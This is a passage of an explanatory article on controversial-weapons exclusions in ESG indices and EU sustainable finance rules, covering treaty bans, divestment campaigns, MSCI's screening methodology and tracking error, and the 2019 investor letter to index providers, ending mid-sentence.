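# Controversial-weapons exclusions in ESG indices and EU sustainable finance rules, and whether AI-risk criteria could follow

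## What controversial weapons are and how index and fund rules exclude them

Controversial weapons are weapons that investors refuse to finance because treaties ban them or because many people regard their harm as indiscriminate. Anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions are the usual examples. Campaigners first pressed governments to ban these weapons, then pressed banks and pension funds to drop the companies that make them. Index providers such as MSCI and FTSE Russell, which set the rules for lists of securities and license the lists to funds, later sold indices that exclude these companies. Many of these indices are labelled ESG (environmental, social and governance). The European Union has since written similar exclusions into its sustainable finance rules.

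Similar rules could in principle cover artificial intelligence. An investor might exclude makers of autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without further human intervention, or companies that develop advanced AI without adequate safeguards. How far the weapons precedent applies to AI depends on what the existing exclusions cover, why they cover it, and how they work.

### Why some weapons count as controversial

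International humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, bans some weapons and restricts the use of others, according to *Weapons*, an entry in The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law. States may not use, produce, transfer or stockpile banned weapons. Other weapons are legal but may be used only in certain ways. An army may fire artillery, for example, but not indiscriminately at a town. States usually ban or restrict a weapon because it cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, or because it makes soldiers suffer more than any military purpose requires. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a framework treaty to which states add protocols on particular weapons, is based on the same two concerns, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

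A cluster munition, for example, is a bomb or shell that opens in mid-air and scatters dozens or hundreds of bomblets over an area that can exceed a football field. Many bomblets fail to explode on landing and lie there like mines. Human Rights Watch (2026) reported that cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025. Civilians made up 87 percent of the casualties whose status was recorded.

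Investors borrowed these legal ideas but did not settle on a list of controversial weapons. The term has no universally agreed definition, according to *Controversial Weapons* (2025), an article by Bioy and Dutt for Morningstar Sustainalytics. Sustainalytics is a data vendor, a firm that researches companies' involvement in an activity and sells the findings to investors. The industry association Swiss Sustainable Finance offers one definition. According to a summary by Don't Bank on the Bomb, a campaign against the financing of nuclear weapons, it says that controversial weapons usually meet at least one of three criteria: they have indiscriminate effects, cause disproportionate harm, or are prohibited by an international legal instrument.

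The words "one or more" allow investors to apply different tests. An investor who counts only illegal weapons ends up with a shorter list than one who judges weapons by their effects. Cristian and Schoemaker, in *Controversial Weapons* (2019), pointed out that a legal test leaves out white phosphorus and depleted uranium, since no convention bans either. Sustainalytics judged weapons by their effects and included both.

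### The four treaty bans

The law is clear on four types of weapon because a treaty bans each type entirely. The treaties are the Biological Weapons Convention (1972), the Chemical Weapons Convention (1993), the Mine Ban Treaty, also called the Ottawa Convention (1997), and the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008). States that join a treaty agree not to use, produce, stockpile or transfer the weapon it bans.

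Nearly every state has joined the two older treaties. Bioy and Dutt counted 193 parties to the chemical convention and 189 to the biological one. The mine and cluster treaties have fewer members and have begun to lose some. The United States, Russia, China, India and South Korea belong to neither. Some 165 countries had signed or joined the Mine Ban Treaty by late 2025. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have since left, the last of them in February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Ukraine says it has "suspended" the treaty while the war lasts, which Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not allow. The cluster convention had 112 parties in September 2026. Lithuania was the first to leave it, in March 2025.

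The treaties also give investors technical definitions that an analyst can check a product against. The 2008 convention defines a cluster munition as a conventional munition that disperses or releases explosive submunitions each weighing less than 20 kilograms. It exempts some weapons, such as those with fewer than ten submunitions, provided that each submunition weighs more than four kilograms, engages a single target and has electronic mechanisms to destroy and deactivate itself.

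### The contested types

Among weapons not covered by the four bans, the dispute is mainly about nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five nuclear-armed states (the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom) and bars its other members from making nuclear weapons. In 2017, 122 states at the UN adopted a separate treaty that prohibits nuclear weapons completely, but only for states that join. Don't Bank on the Bomb argues that nuclear weapons have all three marks of a controversial weapon and that the nationality of the maker should not matter. Many investors accept companies that work on nuclear weapons for the five recognised states and exclude those that do so for other states.

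No convention deals specifically with depleted uranium, a dense metal that armies use in armour-piercing rounds, though Belgium forbids financing weapons that contain it. White phosphorus burns on contact with air, and using it as an incendiary weapon against civilians may violate the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Armies also use it for signals and smokescreens, which no treaty bans.

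The number of companies involved varies by weapon type. Bioy and Dutt counted them in autumn 2025 among the more than 25,000 companies that Sustainalytics covers. A company can appear in more than one row.

| Weapon | Legal position | Companies involved, from Bioy and Dutt |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Treaties of 1972 and 1993 ban them | 0 |
| Anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions | Treaties of 1997 and 2008 ban them | 42 |
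| Nuclear weapons | Five recognised powers; a full ban only for members of the 2017 treaty | 110 |
| White phosphorus | No dedicated convention | 59 |
| Depleted uranium | No dedicated convention | 7 |

Most of the 42 mine and cluster companies are in Asia, and all are in countries outside the relevant treaties. A European or American fund can drop them at little cost. The nuclear row includes Airbus, BAE Systems, Boeing and Thales, which are large holdings in any broad fund, so the dispute over nuclear weapons is also about money. As Europe rearms, investors have been moving towards the narrower list. Allianz Global Investors, the asset management arm of Danske Bank and the Belgian bank Belfius have all reopened their portfolios to some nuclear weapons companies. In October 2026 a committee proposed that Norway's sovereign wealth fund be allowed to do the same with Western producers, as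 Wergeland and Lydersen reported in *Ny rapport om oljefond-etikk* (2026). Since 2025, EU sustainable finance law has named only the four treaty-banned types.

### How the campaigns turned to finance

The treaties bind states, and their texts do not address investment. Campaigners came to finance by way of the producers.

In April 1997, eight months before states signed the Mine Ban Treaty, the US government was still refusing to ban mine production, so Human Rights Watch approached the companies involved. Its report *Exposing the Source* (1997) identified 47 US companies that had made mines, their components or their delivery systems. Human Rights Watch wrote to each company asking it to renounce the business. Thirty-four replied and 17 agreed, starting with Motorola. The organisation described the report as the basis for a "stigmatization" campaign, and encouraged divestment and shareholder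 resolutions. Agreeing would cost the companies little, since mines did not appear to bring any of them a significant part of its income.

Belgian banks adopted exclusions next. In October 2003 the group Netwerk Vlaanderen and its partners revealed that the country's five largest bank groups had $1.5 billion invested in 11 arms producers, and asked them to withdraw from the arms industry altogether. The banks waited for the criticism to fade. Its second report, *Cluster Bombs, Landmines, Nuclear Weapons and Depleted Uranium Weapons*, published in April 2004, concentrated on what it called "controversial weapon systems". This narrower focus worked better, and several banks wrote exclusion policies within a year. Belgium also became the first country to forbid investment funds from investing in mine producers.

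Netwerk Vlaanderen's *Banks Disarm(ed)* (2005) described gaps in the policies, bank by bank. AXA's Belgian arm sold its shares in a Singaporean mine producer, as the new law required, but these were less than 2 percent of the AXA group's worldwide stake. Dexia excluded mine producers from its "active (non-index)" funds, so the policy did not cover index funds. For other weapons, Dexia left the choice to its customers, who could buy a sustainable fund if they objected. Netwerk Vlaanderen found it contradictory for a bank to call a weapon unacceptable and keep offering customers investments in its makers.

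In October 2009 the Cluster Munition Coalition, a network of non-governmental organisations, took the campaign international under the name Stop Explosive Investments. The mine and cluster munition treaties both forbid member states to assist anyone in a banned activity, and the coalition argued that "assist" covers investment. The coalition's *Campaign Calls on Governments to Stop Funding Production of Cluster Bombs* (2009) identified 138 financial institutions that together had over $5 billion in loans to producers, over $4.2 billion in investment banking services and $11.8 billion in shares and bonds.

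Nine years later Beenes and Uiterwaal, in *Worldwide Investments in Cluster Munitions* (2018), a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, counted 35 states that had declared investment in cluster munitions prohibited and another 11 that had legislated against it. They also found 110 financial institutions with exclusion policies, 62 of which they judged to have shortcomings. Investment in the producers on their list had fallen in a year from $31 billion to $8.7 billion. Most of the fall came from two US companies, Textron and Orbital ATK, leaving the list after they declared that they no longer made cluster munitions, so it does not by itself show that investors sold anything. Beenes and Uiterwaal attribute the companies' decision to stop production partly to financial pressure.

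The campaign's premise is that there can be no production without money. This applies best to loans and new share issues, which give the producer cash. A fund that buys existing shares on a stock exchange pays the previous owner, so it influences the producer indirectly, through reputation and the cost of raising capital later. Beenes and Uiterwaal still asked institutions to make no exception for "funds that follow an index", an exception Dexia had allowed in 2005.

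### How an index is made and copied

An index is a list of securities with a weight for each, which a provider maintains by published rules. The usual steps are these:

1. The provider defines the market, for example large and medium-sized listed companies in developed countries.
2. It gives each company a weight. In most broad indices this is the market value of the company's freely tradable shares, divided by the total for all companies on the list.
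3. It applies a screen, if the index has one. A screen is a rule that removes companies for a stated involvement or conduct. If the removed companies made up a share *W* of the parent index (the broad index from which the provider started), the provider divides each remaining weight by 1 − *W*, so that the weights again add up to one.
4. It publishes the value of the index and revises the list on fixed dates, often every quarter.

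A passive fund licenses an index and buys the listed companies at the listed weights, or a sample that performs much like the full list. When the index provider adds a company, the fund buys it without anyone at the fund checking whether the company makes cluster bombs. Passive investors may therefore finance producers unwillingly, as Cristian and Schoemaker observed.

They also noted that investors who do exclude the producers face tracking error when they measure themselves against a mainstream index. Tracking error is the standard deviation of the difference between a portfolio's return and its benchmark's return. For a fund that holds the parent index minus the excluded companies, the difference in any one period is

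*R*(fund) − *R*(parent) = *W* / (1 − *W*) × (*R*(parent) − *R*(excluded)),

where *R* stands for return. Suppose the excluded companies make up 1 percent of the parent index and beat it by 20 percentage points in a year. The fund then lags by 0.01/0.99 × 20, or about 0.2 points. With nuclear weapons on the list *W* is larger, and so is the gap.

A manager who has promised to match the parent index has to answer for that gap in returns. If the index provider removes the companies instead, the fund tracks an index without them, and the gap no longer counts against the manager. The investor's return still differs from the broad market's, but the difference now results from the index rule.

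### Where an exclusion can sit

The most direct way to exclude companies is through a fund's own policy. The owner or manager decides which companies to avoid, and the decision applies only to the money they control.

An index rule reaches further than a single fund's rule because every fund that copies the index follows it. The index provider decides which companies to exclude, usually based on a data vendor's findings. The rule's effect depends largely on whether the provider screens the parent index or only sells a screened version alongside it. If the screened version is separate, investors must know that the parent index includes controversial-weapons makers and choose the alternative. If the parent index is screened, investors who want those companies must seek them out.

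A disclosure duty does not require a fund to change its holdings. Under the EU's Sustainable Finance Disclosure Regulation (SFDR), for example, one standard indicator of harm is the share of investments in companies involved in controversial weapons. A fund with 2 percent in such companies can meet the reporting duty by publishing that figure. Pressure to sell then depends on clients reading the figure, whereas an exclusion applies regardless.

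Lawmakers can also make an exclusion a condition of using a label. An index provider that wants to call its product an EU Paris-aligned Benchmark, one of two regulated climate labels, must leave out companies involved in weapons named in EU law. Providers that don't use the label can include those companies. National bans on investing in producers, like Belgium's, apply whether or not a product has a label.

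### Products and conduct

An exclusion also needs a test for which companies it covers, and the ethical rules of Norway's wealth fund contain both common kinds. Section 3 of the Norwegian government's *Guidelines for Observation and Exclusion of companies from the Government Pension Fund* (2022), which have since come under review, deals with products. It bars the fund from holding companies that develop or produce weapons, or key components of weapons, that violate fundamental humanitarian principles in normal use. The examples include nuclear weapons and blinding lasers as well as the four treaty-banned types. The weapons rule has no revenue threshold, although the same section sets one of 30 percent for coal.

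Section 4 deals with conduct. Norges Bank, the central bank, may exclude a company when there is an unacceptable risk that it contributes to harms such as serious human rights violations or severe environmental damage. Ordinary artillery shells are not on the weapons list, but the bank can still exclude a company for selling them to a state that uses them in serious and systematic violations of the laws of war. In judging such cases, the bank may consider how severe the violations are, how likely new ones are and what the company is doing to prevent them. An independent Council on Ethics makes the recommendation to the bank after showing the company a draft.

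A product test has a yes-or-no answer, which makes it look simpler, but someone still has to find out whether a company makes the product. Beenes and Uiterwaal accepted a clear description of a contract in a trade journal, or a line in a recent government budget, as evidence. They counted a company as a producer if any of its turnover came from cluster munitions or their key components, because a group can move profits from one business to another. They warned that their list was incomplete because public information was lacking.

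Components are harder still. Many of the firms that Human Rights Watch named in 1997 sold tiny electronic parts that could equally go into pagers or refrigerators, and some objected that they were not "mine producers". Motorola promised to do everything reasonably possible to avoid "knowingly" selling parts for mines, and it needed a forty-page guideline to explain to its subsidiaries how to do so.

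## MSCI's indexes without controversial weapons, 2011 to today

MSCI, one of the largest index providers, has run a product test of this kind since 2011. In 2013, investors used its indexes as benchmarks for about $8 trillion. MSCI publishes its rules, consultation papers and returns, so readers can trace its screen from the choice of weapons to the cost for investors.

### The 2011 launch

In June 2011 MSCI launched nine indexes that left out companies involved in cluster bombs, landmines, chemical and biological weapons, and depleted uranium weapons. According to A-Team Insight's *MSCI Expands Family of ESG Indices*, the launch announcement cited a growing number of initiatives in Europe and Australia considering bans on investing in such weapons. MSCI aimed the indexes at pension funds and other large institutions, which could use them instead of drawing up their own exclusion lists.

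The asset manager BlackRock was a customer for the indexes from the start and planned to launch a series of index funds based on them in July. MSCI had spent the first months of the year consulting investors and their advisers in Europe and the United States about its index designs.

In its first rulebook, MSCI (2011) took as its parent the All Country World Index (ACWI), which holds large and medium-sized companies in developed and emerging markets. It removed a company that met any one of four tests:

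- The company made one of the weapons.
- It made a key component of one.
- It owned 20 percent or more of such a maker, or 50 percent or more if the owner was a financial company.
- Such a maker owned 50 percent or more of it.

MSCI set no minimum for revenue. Any identifiable revenue from the weapons was enough, a rule it called "zero tolerance".

### Three more weapons in 2018

In an October consultation, MSCI (2017) proposed adding three types of weapons: lasers that blind permanently, weapons that injure with fragments X-rays cannot detect, and incendiary weapons that use white phosphorus. The additions would "reflect consensus in the market", and the weapons investors named most often were those that treaties widely ban or restrict. The international rules on all three types were already more than twenty years old, so the proposal followed a change in investors' opinion, or in MSCI's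 reading of it, rather than a new treaty.

Investors had until the end of January 2018 to respond. MSCI released the results on 1 February, according to its *Proposed Methodology for Indexes Excluding Tobacco Companies* (2018). MSCI keeps responses confidential unless a respondent asks for publication, so outsiders cannot tell which investors wanted the additions or whether any objected. In the new rulebook that May, MSCI (2018) listed all seven types but was less strict about the three new ones, applying the test for makers of key components only to the original four.

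In the 2017 consultation's survey of MSCI index families, eleven already excluded controversial weapons. Seven did not, including the families that excluded coal or fossil fuels. The ACWI Low Carbon Target index had 0.74 percent of its weight in companies that the weapons screen would have removed. MSCI proposed excluding such companies from all its ESG indexes as "worst offenders", arguing that investors broadly agreed on this minimum. The proposal did not cover the parent indexes, and in 2019 a group of investors asked index providers to screen those too.

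### A definition after the list

MSCI first wrote down a definition of controversial weapons in November 2024, thirteen years after it drew up the first list. In the current rulebook, dated December, MSCI (2025) gives two criteria and states that every listed weapon meets at least one. The first is that treaties widely ban or restrict the weapon, and enough relevant countries have ratified them to matter to international investors. The second is that national rules prohibit investing in it.

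Of the seven types, cluster bombs, landmines, and chemical and biological weapons meet both criteria. Depleted uranium qualifies only through national laws such as Belgium's. For the three types added in 2018, MSCI cites no national ban on investment and relies on protocols to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

Those protocols are weaker than the four treaty bans. According to a summary by SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, one prohibits the use of weapons with undetectable fragments, another prohibits the use and transfer of blinding lasers, and a third only limits the use of incendiary weapons. By that summary, none of the three forbids making these weapons, but MSCI excludes companies that do.

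Of the weapons MSCI excludes, white phosphorus fits the treaty cited for it worst. MSCI cites the protocol on incendiary weapons, but Human Rights Watch's *Myths and Realities About Incendiary Weapons* (2018) explains that the protocol covers only munitions "primarily designed" to set fires or burn people. White phosphorus munitions fall outside it because armies design them to make smoke. They still burn people, at about 815 degrees Celsius and often down to the bone. An investor may well want to avoid them for that reason, but the protocol gives little support for excluding them.

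Conversely, MSCI's list leaves out nuclear weapons, although they have two marks of a controversial weapon in its definition. The Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts them, and only four UN member states (India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan) have never joined it. A single warhead could also kill a great many people. The criteria therefore don't fully explain the list. MSCI attributes the list to the views of institutional investors, which it gathered in past consultations, and promises to consult the market before any change. A new treaty or national law can prompt a consultation but does not automatically add a weapon.

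### How the current screen works

The screen now starts from the MSCI Global Investable Market Indexes, a wider set than ACWI that includes small companies. MSCI also supplies the data for the screen through a subsidiary, MSCI Solutions, which researches what each company makes and who owns it.

The index uses the research as a set of yes-or-no fields. In a consultation paper that February, MSCI (2024) listed eighteen of them, such as whether a company makes blinding lasers or is owned by a maker of depleted uranium weapons. A "yes" in any field removes the company from the index. The latest rulebook no longer uses the phrase "zero tolerance", but it no longer mentions revenue either, and a company with a tiny business in these weapons still fails. MSCI is more lenient with tobacco. It removes every producer, but removes shops and suppliers only if they get 5 percent or more of their revenue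 from tobacco.

The screen reaches further down the supply chain for some weapons than for others. For cluster munitions, MSCI also excludes companies that make components or delivery platforms. For landmines, it also covers essential components, including those with civilian uses, and it includes anti-vehicle mines, which the Mine Ban Treaty does not ban. For chemical and biological weapons, it also covers critical components. For depleted uranium, it covers weapons, ammunition and armour. For the three types added in 2018, which include blinding lasers, it excludes only companies that make the weapons themselves, not those that make parts.

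A company that makes no weapons can still fail the screen because of who owns it or what it owns. If a cluster-bomb maker owns 60 percent of a software company, the software company fails. An industrial group fails if it holds 20 percent or more of a weapons maker, while a bank or fund provider may hold up to half. Between 2020 and 2023, companies in information technology and finance failed the ownership tests, while the companies directly involved in weapons were all in the materials and industrial sectors.

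Until 2024, MSCI let companies it had not yet researched into the screened index, so Uber and the battery maker LG Energy Solution joined before MSCI had checked them for weapons. MSCI weighed the "headline risk" of finding a weapons maker in the index against the higher tracking error from leaving out harmless companies. Since August 2024 it has kept unassessed companies out if they belong to the capital goods or materials industry groups. At each review in 2022 and 2023, MSCI found at most two unassessed companies in the sectors concerned, with a combined weight of no more than 0.033 percent of ACWI, and none later failed the screen.

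Changes take effect at the close of the last business day of February, May, August and November. MSCI normally uses the data available at the end of the previous month, and announces the new list nine business days ahead. It does not remove a company between reviews for becoming involved in controversial weapons. If MSCI Solutions reports on 1 August that a company has begun making cluster munitions, the finding comes too late for the August review, and funds that track the index can hold the shares until the end of November.

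### Where nuclear weapons went

MSCI does screen for nuclear weapons in a different product, the ESG Screened Indexes, which it launched in October. MSCI (2018) described these indexes as excluding companies with revenue from controversial and nuclear weapons, civilian firearms, tobacco and some fossil fuels. The indexes have separate rules for nuclear weapons and controversial weapons.

Seven years later MSCI proposed to relax it. In a consultation that November, MSCI (2025) reported that the controversial-weapons rule removed three companies from MSCI World, its index of 23 developed markets, with a combined 0.44 percent of the index's weight. The nuclear rule removed 17 companies with a combined 1.76 percent, including RTX, Boeing, Honeywell, Airbus and Safran.

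The proposal would limit the nuclear rule to what MSCI calls primary involvement: warheads and missiles, fissile material, and components or delivery platforms that serve only nuclear weapons. Companies that provide support services, or equipment that also has other uses, would be allowed. Five companies would return to the screened version of MSCI World: Rolls-Royce, Thales, Leonardo, Wärtsilä and Dassault Aviation. MSCI cited changing political views of defence, especially in Europe, and a tracking error that had grown over the previous three years. It also asked whether it should keep a nuclear rule at all.

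MSCI proposed no change to the controversial-weapons rule, which would still remove the same three companies. Europe's turn towards defence put pressure on the broader exclusion of nuclear contractors, which are large and mostly Western.

### The same company on different lists

Other research firms use different criteria. ISS STOXX, a German-based group that owns the index provider STOXX and sells research on companies, describes its method in *Controversial Weapons Research* (2026). For Sustainalytics, the comparison uses the list given by Cristian and Schoemaker (2019).

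| Weapon | MSCI's indexes without controversial weapons | ISS STOXX | Sustainalytics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mines | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anti-vehicle mines | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
| Cluster munitions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Depleted uranium | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| White phosphorus | Yes, in incendiary weapons | Yes | Yes |
| Other incendiary weapons | Not listed | Yes | Not listed |
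| Blinding lasers | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
| Undetectable fragments | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
| Nuclear weapons | Not listed | Yes | Yes |

All three lists include the four treaty-banned types, and none includes autonomous weapons. The last row shows the difference that matters most for a portfolio.

MSCI's nuclear rule excludes Thales, the French defence and electronics group, for making components of nuclear delivery systems. Thales would have returned to the Screened index under the 2025 proposal, so no other rule in that family excludes it, including the one for controversial weapons. Sustainalytics treats nuclear weapons as controversial and included Thales in its 2025 count. A fund that promises to avoid controversial weapons can therefore hold Thales if it relies on MSCI's definition, but must sell if it applies the whole Sustainalytics list.

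Thales is also a borderline case on white phosphorus. ISS's *Incendiary Weapons and the Privatization of Arms Control* quotes the company as saying that it makes no incendiary weapons and uses white phosphorus only in smokescreen equipment, which brought in no revenue in 2019 or 2020. Read literally, MSCI's rule on "incendiary weapons using white phosphorus" does not cover smoke equipment. ISS STOXX could judge the same product differently, because it has a category for white phosphorus weapons in general and disregards revenue.

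Thales began a programme to replace white phosphorus in 2018, the year MSCI added the substance to the list. The company acknowledged that campaigners and financial institutions often class it as controversial. That suggests some pressure from investors, though Thales did not link the decision to MSCI's index in its statement.

MSCI's index must either keep or exclude a company, whereas ISS STOXX gives each company a red, amber or green signal and a score from 10 to 1. These reflect how well ISS STOXX has verified the company's involvement and how close that involvement is. ISS STOXX distinguishes key components from minor ones, and parts designed for the weapon from parts sold off the shelf. It also traces ownership up to the ultimate parent and lets companies comment on a draft. Clients can decide for themselves whether to sell companies rated amber, so two investors who buy the same research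 can end up with different portfolios.

An asset manager's own list can be even broader. Van Lanschot Kempen's *Exclusion List* gives one reason for each exclusion. It lists Fluor and General Dynamics for nuclear weapons, and BAE Systems for "weapon trade", which is not a type of weapon. For cluster munitions, it lists the state-owned China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation and two satellite companies in its group, China Satellite Communications and China Spacesat.

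### How much the screen removes

Few companies fail MSCI's screen. Between 12 and 17 securities in ACWI and its small-company extension failed each year from 2019 to 2023. Of the 13 that failed in 2023, 11 did so for direct involvement and two through ownership.

MSCI's factsheets compare each screened index with its parent. They do not list the combined weight *W* of the excluded companies, but readers can calculate it because removing those companies multiplies every remaining weight by 1/(1 − *W*). At the end of 2025 the ten largest companies made up 27.38 percent of MSCI World and 27.50 percent of the MSCI World index without controversial weapons, so *W* = 1 − 27.38/27.50, or about 0.44 percent. That matches the figure in the November consultation. The same calculation works for MSCI ACWI and MSCI Emerging Markets.

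| Parent index and date | Constituents, parent | Constituents, screened | Weight removed | Annual return over ten years, parent | Annual return over ten years, screened | Tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World, 31 December 2025 | 1,320 | 1,315 | 0.44% | 12.74% | 12.76% | 0.10% |
| ACWI, 28 November 2025 | 2,517 | 2,503 | 0.44% | 11.41% | 11.43% | 0.09% |
| Emerging Markets, 30 January 2026 | 1,196 | 1,185 | 0.95% | 10.53% | 10.50% | 0.09% |

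Some of the companies missing from the screened indexes may not be weapons makers. The indexes also leave out some unassessed companies, and companies new to the parent index are not added until the next review.

The screened World index and its parent have had nearly the same returns. An investment of $10,000 in the screened index at the end of 2015 would have grown to about $33,200 ten years later, before fees and taxes, about $60 more than in the parent. From 2012 to 2025, the screened index beat its parent in six years and fell behind in eight. Its largest lead was 0.32 percentage points, in 2020, and its largest shortfall was 0.20, in 2017. The exclusion was too small to affect returns much, so these results do not show that avoiding weapons raises returns.

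On 31 August 2026 the screened World index had 1,274 constituents with a combined market value of $91.2 trillion, according to its MSCI index page. If the excluded share was still 0.44 percent, the excluded companies were worth about $400 billion. Both figures measure the value of companies' shares, not the money in funds that follow the index.

The same page and the three factsheets still describe the screen as covering cluster bombs, landmines, chemical and biological weapons and depleted uranium. They omit the types MSCI added in 2018. The full list of weapon types is on the product page for MSCI's *Global ex Controversial Weapons Indexes*, which also offers a list of the excluded companies.

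### What exclusion costs

The size of the excluded group largely determines how far a screened index can drift from its parent. Let *K* be the return of the companies that the screen keeps and *E* the return of those it excludes. The screened index returns *K* and the parent returns (1 − *W*) × *K* + *W* × *E*, so the gap in returns takes a simpler form than before:

*K* − *R*(parent) = *W* × (*K* − *E*).

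If *W* stays roughly constant, the standard deviation of the gap is *W* times the standard deviation of *K* − *E*. Writing σ for the latter,

tracking error = *W* × σ.

Suppose the excluded companies make up 0.5 percent of the parent index, and the difference between their return and that of the other companies has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points a year. The tracking error is 0.005 × 20, or 0.1 percentage points. In a typical year, the screened index's return is within about a tenth of a point of its parent's.

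MSCI's reported tracking error for the World index is also 0.10 percent. With *W* at 0.44 percent, that implies a σ of about 23 points, which is plausible for a handful of companies mostly in one industry. The match is only approximate because MSCI calculates tracking error over the period since 2006, partly from simulated returns, and *W* has changed since then. In emerging markets, dividing the reported tracking error by the latest weight gives a σ of less than 10 points, which is suspiciously low for so few companies. The excluded group was probably smaller for most of the period.

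Tracking error measures how much the gap varies, not which index will do better. The average cost depends on whether the excluded companies outperform the rest over the long run. If they beat the others by five points every year, an investor without them would earn 0.025 points less a year (0.005 × 5), or $2.50 on $10,000.

Nuclear weapons are a harder case for index investors because, by the same formula, excluding them produces a larger tracking error. Leaving out the companies that the nuclear rule removed in 2025, which made up 1.76 percent of MSCI World, would produce a tracking error of about 0.35 points with the same σ of 20, more than three times as much as in the first example. Microsoft alone weighed more than all of these companies together, at 4.12 percent of MSCI World at the end of 2025, and leaving it out would produce a tracking error of about 0.8 points on the same assumption.

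## The 2019 investor letter asking for exclusion from mainstream indices

An investor who wants to avoid controversial weapons can choose one of MSCI's screened indexes, but the parent indexes still include companies that make these weapons. In February 2019, more than 140 institutions asked MSCI and four other index providers to remove those companies from the parent indexes.

### How the campaign grew

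Swiss Sustainable Finance, an association whose members include banks, investors and universities, organised the letter with the asset manager Pictet. The association launched the initiative in August 2018. The first 60 or so backers were Swiss and managed about $2 trillion. A month later, foreign institutions such as the Dutch bank ING and the Church of England had joined, bringing the total to 80 backers with $3 trillion, according to Swissinfo.

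The *Open Letter to Global Index Providers* is dated 31 January 2019. It went to FTSE Russell, Morningstar, MSCI, S&P Dow Jones Indices and STOXX, and appeared on 11 February in the Financial Times and two Swiss newspapers, according to Swiss Sustainable Finance's *Investors join forces to exclude controversial weapons manufacturers from mainstream indices* (2019). The investors who had signed by then managed $6.8 trillion. This figure covered all their assets under management, whether or not they tracked an index, and a footnote warned that some assets might be counted twice.

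More institutions signed after publication. The letter had 155 signatories a week later, 172 by September 2019 and 176 by 16 December 2020, when Swiss Sustainable Finance's *Open letter to index providers on controversial weapons exclusions* (2020) listed them by country. Later signatories included two large asset managers, Amundi and Schroders. More than half of the 176 were Swiss, and only seven were American. BlackRock and Vanguard, the two largest managers of index funds, did not sign.

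### The case for a new default

The signatories first claimed that excluding these weapons had become normal. Exclusion screens, most commonly for controversial weapons, covered $15 trillion of investments worldwide in 2016, up from $8 trillion in 2012. In Europe they covered 48 percent of professionally managed assets. The signatories also named eight countries with laws against financing the producers, including Switzerland, France and New Zealand, based on Swiss Sustainable Finance's survey *Controversial Weapons Exclusions* (2017).

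Mainstream indices still included producers of controversial weapons, which the signatories said affected both active and passive investors. Active investors who exclude these producers take on extra tracking error against a standard index. Passive investors mostly copy indices that exclude no companies, so they hold the producers automatically. Many don't know they hold them, and others can't find an index fund that leaves them out.

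The signatories asked index providers to make exclusion the default by removing controversial-weapons producers from their mainstream indices. Anyone who still wanted those companies could "use a specialist index, or invest directly".

The default matters because many investors never depart from it, even when they can choose between a screened and an unscreened index. Suppose funds with $100 billion track an index in which the producers make up 0.44 percent, so they hold $440 million of the producers' shares. If the provider adds a screened version and investors move 5 percent of the money to it, the funds still hold $418 million. If the provider instead screens the main index and investors move 5 percent of the money to an unscreened version, the funds hold $22 million.

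The tracking-error argument is weaker than the argument about passive funds. The signatories wrote that the producers had only a marginal weight in global indices, and leaving them out of MSCI World produces a tracking error of about 0.1 percent. An active manager could also avoid the problem by adopting a screened benchmark. Bailey (2019), in *Could arms manufacturers be removed from market indices?*, explained that many don't because they fear an openly ESG benchmark would mark their fund as "green". They therefore compare themselves with an index that includes companies they are not allowed to buy. Bailey expected this problem to worsen as the list of unacceptable companies grew.

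Edward Mason of the Church Commissioners for England, who manage the Church's investments, told Swissinfo that responsible owners object when index funds oblige them to own companies that breach international treaties. That objection applies however small the companies' weight in the index is.

The signatories also wrote that everyone who tracks a mainstream index helps finance the producers. This is true only indirectly for funds that buy existing shares. Eric Borremans of Pictet told Swissinfo, more cautiously, that if index rules excluded the producers, investors around the world might drop them, which would raise their cost of capital. An optional index could have the same effect only if a great many investors chose it.

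### Which weapons the signatories meant

The letter covered cluster munitions, anti-personnel mines, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A footnote limited the nuclear part to weapons made for countries that have not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The request therefore applied to a company that built nuclear missiles for India, but not to one that built them for the United States or France.

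Don't Bank on the Bomb objected that the signatories were in effect accepting the roughly 14,000 nuclear weapons of Russia and the United States. More than ten signatories had their own policies against all nuclear weapons makers. The Swiss pension fund of the International Committee of the Red Cross also signed, although the Red Cross campaigns for the abolition of all nuclear weapons. Don't Bank on the Bomb suspected that a handful of investors had insisted on the footnote, and complained that some were now citing the letter as a reason to keep nuclear weapons makers in their index funds.

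The footnote made the request much easier to grant. When MSCI later measured both groups, companies that failed its nuclear rule accounted for four times as much of MSCI World's weight as those that failed its controversial-weapons rule. If the list had included all nuclear weapons makers, the signatories could hardly have called the excluded weight marginal.

The signatories attached a definition of controversial weapons but no list of companies. Sabine Döbeli, the head of Swiss Sustainable Finance, acknowledged in Portfolio Adviser's *Are you investing in controversial weapons?* that research firms used considerably different definitions and that the information was hard to get from companies. An index provider that agreed would have had to pick one list and defend it to every user of its main index.

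### What the providers answered

MSCI refused. *Scientific Beta takes aim at MSCI's stance on controversial weapons* (ETF Strategy, 2019) reports its argument that a broad index weighted by market value has to represent all the investment opportunities in its segment, so it cannot contain an ESG filter by default. When the US senator Marco Rubio asked that year why MSCI was adding hundreds of Chinese companies to its emerging markets index, its chief executive, Henry Fernandez, similarly replied that companies qualify by standardised attributes such as size and liquidity, without any subjective judgement of their basic practices.

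S&P Dow Jones Indices said it offered a range of ESG indices for investors who wanted to avoid certain companies, to accommodate "the diversity of investor viewpoints and objectives". Many of the providers pointed to such products, according to Don't Bank on the Bomb, which considered this no answer at all. The signatories knew that screened indices existed and had asked for exclusions from the mainstream ones. Customer choice is also a poor argument against their proposal, because investors could still have bought an unscreened index.

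The sharpest reply to MSCI came from a smaller competitor. Scientific Beta (2019), an index provider set up by the French business school EDHEC, made three points through its chief executive, Noël Amenc:

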